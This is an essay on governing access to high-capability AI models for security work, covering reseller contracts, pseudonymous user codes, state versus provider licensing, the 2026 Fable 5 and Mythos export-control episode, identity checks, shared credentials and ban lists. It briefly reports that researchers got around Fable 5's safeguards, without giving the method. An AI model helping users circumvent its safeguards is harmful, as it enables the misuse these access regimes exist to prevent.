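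A ban also doesn't help providers detect resale that a customer hides. Proxy networks already send many people's requests through accounts that look ordinary, and an approved firm could do the same on a small scale. Providers would have to spot it from the traffic, for example when an account that supposedly belongs to five testers sends requests around the clock in a dozen languages.

### Passing duties down by contract

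Contracts can address misuse by end users while leaving the app market open. AWS makes its customers responsible for what their end users put into a model and for what comes out. For some resold access, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* goes further. It lets Google store and review prompts, and it requires resellers to include equivalent terms in their own contracts. A company usually can't enforce a contract it didn't sign, so the reseller must also give Google rights that Google can enforce directly against the reseller's customer.

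App makers have to pay for the checks they promise to make, which is harder for a two-person start-up than for a bank. The duty to prevent misuse is also less likely to reach the end user when access passes through more companies. If each of three companies has a 90% chance of passing the duty on and enforcing it, the duty reaches the end user only about 73% of the time.

The provider usually can't see whether an intermediary is keeping its promise. Opioid distributors could lose their licences, yet many still shipped suspicious orders. An app maker that risks only a closed account has less to fear, although losing access to the model could put it out of business. A stronger contract would let the provider audit the app maker's checks, or send test users to see whether the app stops misuse.

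### Having intermediaries report up

Reporting suspected misuse to the model provider may help it connect evidence from different apps, but can also expose confidential work. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 applied on every platform at launch, and that the company could keep flagged text for up to two years. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of the model in response (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). App makers have another reason to object, because a provider that sells its own coding assistant would learn about a competitor's customers.

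An app maker could reveal less by assigning each user a random code, attaching it to their requests and keeping the names to itself. The provider could then group the intruder's 400 requests, review them together and ask the app maker to block that code, without affecting the other 49,999 users. The police could get the name from the app maker through a legal demand. Giving the same person a different code in each app would prevent providers from tracking innocent people across services, but also from tracking an intruder.

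The codes are only as reliable as the app maker's sign-up process. An intruder who opens ten accounts gets ten codes, and an app maker that asks only for an email address may never notice. A dishonest app maker could also give every request a new code to hide what its users were doing. The provider could detect this because almost no code would appear twice, but an app maker that spread each user's requests over a few dozen codes would be much harder to catch.

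## Whether the state or the seller should decide who qualifies

A stricter sign-up process would make those codes more reliable, but somebody has to decide what a user must prove. In most of the older regimes, a public body decides. The DEA registers pharmacies, national authorities license private buyers of explosives ingredients, and the US Commerce Department approves foreign companies for sensitive exports. AI companies mostly choose their own approved users, as DNA suppliers do.

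The difference matters most to applicants who are refused. Before the DEA denies a registration, it must give its reasons and offer a hearing, and the applicant can challenge a denial in court. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a refused applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. The company can also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

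### Speed and technical knowledge

A company can change its rules much faster than an agency. In 2020 the DEA proposed its seven-day limit on investigating suspicious orders, and it hadn't adopted the limit by July 2026. OpenAI began its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, added tiers and a specialised model in April, and had renamed and reorganised the programme by late 2026. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three after only about six months of trusted access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

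Legislators could reduce the delay by writing a general test into law and letting an agency update the details. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends this kind of power for the criteria that determine which models the US government reviews.

Providers also know more about their own models. They can see which requests the safeguards block and whether an approved user's requests match the work described in the application. If a new model is much better at writing attack code, the provider can tighten access to that model without restricting the others. An agency could hire people with the same skills, but it would still depend on the provider for records of those requests.

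OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers clear, objective criteria that computers can increasingly apply, and it planned to approve thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its cybersecurity action plan adds that attackers will not wait while a very small number of approved partners get the best tools.

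This is a good argument against short lists that officials or executives draw up by hand. It is weaker against public licensing in general, since governments issue millions of driving licences on objective criteria. OpenAI's criteria may be objective, but OpenAI writes them and can change them.

### Providers as kingmakers

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that AI companies were helping decide which security firms could use the strongest tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model with unusual hacking ability, and Anthropic had just extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but they now need access to models too. Axios left open whether approved firms would find flaws and build products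 that their competitors couldn't match.

The providers have a conflict of interest because they also sell security products. Anthropic offers Claude Security, and OpenAI says its Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April 2026. A security firm that applies for looser safeguards may therefore be asking a competitor for permission. The provider could gain by delaying a rival's application, or by approving a large customer too easily. Neither company is known to have done this, but a refused firm would have no way to find out whether competition had influenced the decision.

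A public licence could reduce this conflict and give every applicant the same test, whichever provider they chose. The state must also respect constitutional rights that don't limit a private company's freedom to turn a customer away. If US courts treat a model's software or output as speech, the First Amendment would probably require a government licensing scheme to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge.

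### How far the US government has entered

The US government already takes part in some of these decisions through joint reviews with Anthropic for Specialized Access, the company's highest tier. A firm that tests power grids therefore has to satisfy both Anthropic and the government.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the government a role before release as well. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

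The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. A security firm left off a list of partners would be in an even weaker position because it takes no part in the discussion.

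Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, a compulsory power, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

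On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the authorisation letter, which named the approved organisations in an annex and covered their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

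The annex worked much like the Commerce Department's Validated End User programme, which clears foreign buyers in advance, except that the department publishes that programme's criteria and the names of the approved companies. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked", in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. A source told Reuters that many of the companies were already partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software. The government's list therefore seems to have drawn partly on Anthropic's earlier choices.

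The routes to approval differ mainly in what the decision-maker must publish and what a refused applicant can do:

| Approval | Who decides | Published criteria | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | DEA | Yes, in statute | Hearing, then court |
| EU licence for explosives ingredients | National authority | Yes, in the regulation | Appeal |
| Anthropic's lower two tiers | Anthropic | Yes, on its website | New application after seven days |
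| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government | Partly | New application after seven days |
| Mythos 5 list of June 2026 | Commerce Department | None | Unclear |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the Mythos decision. It said the government had requested the limit and that it had shared the names of its first partners with officials. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

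The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does. A developer that has seen Anthropic lose two models to an order will find it hard to refuse a request. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is unchecked discretion, which could let a president secretly give early access to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's.

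The author, Adam Conner, returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. He noted that the government still had not published the framework, which it had reportedly finished in early August. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Both articles are one person's argument, but other critics reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

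Lawyers at Just Security point out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without existing statutory authority or a new law, and they expect courts to block any attempt. This limits the executive order, but the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which a statute does authorize. That statute also exempts most decisions from the usual court challenges to agency action. The government can therefore keep the framework formally voluntary and still make it risky to refuse. The phrase "licensing in practice" describes June and July 2026 well. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how often the government has since asked a developer to delay a release or drop a partner.

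The episode weakens the case for public decisions more than it helps the case for private ones. The state gives reasons, allows appeals and treats applicants equally because laws require it to, and no such laws governed the June list. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. A hospital refused by a provider could easily have the same complaint about the provider.

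The withdrawal may also have prevented little misuse. Every other model Anthropic tested, including several older Claude models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration attack that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, though it says Commerce Department testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The government also had concerns beyond this technique. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

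Anthropic now wants the government's role written into law, with transparent rules that apply equally to all leading developers. The Center for American Progress asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

### Documents and face scans

Government photo IDs and live selfies are more sensitive than passwords because their owners can't easily replace them. Providers often leave identity checks to contractors. OpenAI, for example, has used Persona to verify API customers. Each contractor that keeps such records gives thieves another target. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled customer support.

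Verification also links a user's legal name to their requests. A security researcher's requests may reveal flaws a client hasn't yet fixed, or an investigation into a criminal group. Because Anthropic normally retains approved users' data, the name and the requests can stay linked for some time. That link helps investigators after misuse, but honest users lose just as much privacy.

Moving the decision to the state would not remove this burden. A rule based on nationality could increase it, because a provider would have to check every user's citizenship to keep serving the eligible ones. An identity check designed to stop banned users from returning may not record citizenship, and Anthropic had no way to add a citizenship check overnight.

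### Delays and exclusions

Some applicants get access quickly. On 26 September 2026 the German blogger van de Meer (2026) described in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how a safeguard had stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and passed the work to a weaker model. Van de Meer applied to the old single-level programme that day and got access.

Offensive specialists wait longer for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but in October it warned that high demand was causing delays. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where the joint reviews take longer. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. That helps a team whose main work is defence, but a penetration tester may still be unable to do the job the client has paid for.

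The applicant's own institution can add to the delay. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power, then followed one award at a US university. The provider had awarded a 25-seat workspace, but university policy required a review even for free AI tools. The researcher requested the review, limiting the work to public or unrestricted data, and received an automatic ticket. When the study ended eighteen days later, the university had not given a substantive reply.

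That is a single case, and Lavinda was both the study's author and the researcher waiting for the workspace, so we can't infer from it how long universities usually take. But it shows why a provider's count of approvals can overstate how many people are able to work. Seven of the ten programmes reported no figures on use or results.

Five of the ten programmes accepted only certain types of institution. For example, someone who finds security flaws for a living but has no company can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. One reason for the rule is that a company has registered offices, contracts and colleagues who might notice misuse. But the rule treats the lack of an employer as a sign of risk, and some of the people it excludes will be more careful than those it admits.

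Foreign users have the least control over decisions made in the United States. In late June, governments and companies abroad didn't know when they would regain access to the two Claude models, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on Washington. If US officials take part in every Specialized Access review, a European firm that tests European power grids needs a foreign government's cooperation. If the seller alone decided, the firm would still depend on a US company, but that company would have a commercial reason to want it as a customer.

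The published figures count only planned or approved users. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it refuses, how often it reverses a refusal, or whether small and foreign applicants do worse than others. Both companies say they want to help legitimate defenders. Anthropic says it is working to reduce mistaken blocks on its public models. OpenAI uses automated checks to serve more people without deciding each case by hand. Automation can shorten the wait, but when the software misreads an applicant's document, a human needs to correct the mistake.

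### Accredited verifiers

A third party, rather than a provider or a ministry, could check an applicant's identity, qualifications and employer, and each provider could then decide what to allow. Anthropic already relies on outside checks for Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify if it is accredited by CREST, an industry body, or approved under CHECK, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for firms that test government systems. Firms approved to assess cloud services for the US government also qualify.

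These bodies were judging security firms long before the AI programmes existed, so they know what competent testing looks like. They have no AI model to sell, which reduces the conflict of interest. Accreditation shows that a firm can do the work, but not that every client has authorised it. It also costs money, which favours established firms, though Anthropic's separate route for smaller firms reduces this problem.

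If applicants choose and pay their verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient. Suppose two verifiers charge the same fee, but one refuses 20% of applicants and the other refuses 2%. Dishonest applicants will go to the more lenient one, and so will many honest applicants who want to avoid a mistaken refusal. A public body would therefore have to accredit the verifiers, test them with false applications and remove those that approve too many of them. It would supervise perhaps a dozen verifiers instead of deciding thousands of applications, and it could hear appeals.

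### One credential for several providers

A verifier could also issue a digital credential that several providers accept. The engineer would show a passport and proof of employment once, and the verifier would sign a statement, for example that the holder is a certified tester at a registered company until next June. Each provider could check the signature without seeing the passport. The engineer could use a different pseudonym with each provider so the companies couldn't combine their records. The verifier could disclose the engineer's name if a court ordered it.

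This would save applicants time and leave fewer copies of their documents. It would also make each mistake more serious. Suppose three providers each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and wrongly approve 2% of intruders, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who applies to all three would face these chances:

| | Separate decisions | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant shut out everywhere | 0.1% | 10% |
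| Intruder approved somewhere | about 6% | 2% |
| Intruder approved everywhere | 0.0008% | 2% |

The shared credential gives intruders fewer chances to find a careless reviewer, but an intruder who obtains it can use all three services. An honest applicant whom the verifier wrongly refuses can use none of them. If the three providers checked applicants separately, they would in practice ask for similar evidence and make similar mistakes, so the difference between the two systems would be smaller than it seems. Still, the more providers rely on one credential, the stronger the case for giving refused applicants a right to written reasons and a quick independent appeal.

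The credential also has to be easy to cancel. If an engineer leaves the company or a thief gets the login, every provider needs to know quickly. Providers could check a list of cancelled credentials at each login, or the verifier could issue credentials that last only a few days. The credential would establish only who someone was, so each provider could still decide what that person could do and set stricter rules for new models.

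### Shared lists of banned users

A credential helps honest users move between providers. But a user banned by one provider for building ransomware can often open an account with another, which may not know about the ban. A shared list of banned users would prevent this.

US antitrust law can allow such a list. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders had been ordering all the cement for one job from each of several makers at a guaranteed price, which let them take the surplus and profit from it if the market price rose. The makers began exchanging details of these contracts, and the Supreme Court held that sellers could share information to protect themselves from fraud. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is much riskier, especially if together they control something the customer needs to stay in business. A security firm that all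 the leading providers agreed to reject could have a serious claim. It is safer for each provider to share the reason for a ban and the strength of the evidence, and for the others to decide for themselves.

EU data protection rules also allow companies to process data about criminal offences only where the law specifically authorises it, so a list of suspected criminals might need legislation. Identifying people reliably is difficult too, because email addresses are easy to replace and passport numbers are sensitive. Scrambling passport numbers before sharing them would give little protection, since a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can scramble and compare them all within minutes. The list would be safer with a clearinghouse that held the secret key needed for matching and told a provider only whether an applicant was on the list.

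Even an accurate provider would put some innocent people on the list. If it banned 10,000 users a year and 2% of the bans were mistakes, 200 people would risk losing access to every participating service. US banks already consult shared files on people whose accounts other banks have closed. If a bank turns someone down because of such a file, credit-reporting law requires it to name the company that supplied the file, and the person can dispute errors. AI providers could adopt the same rules and let entries expire after a few years. They could also list only confirmed serious misuse, which would exclude users who had only triggered a classifier.
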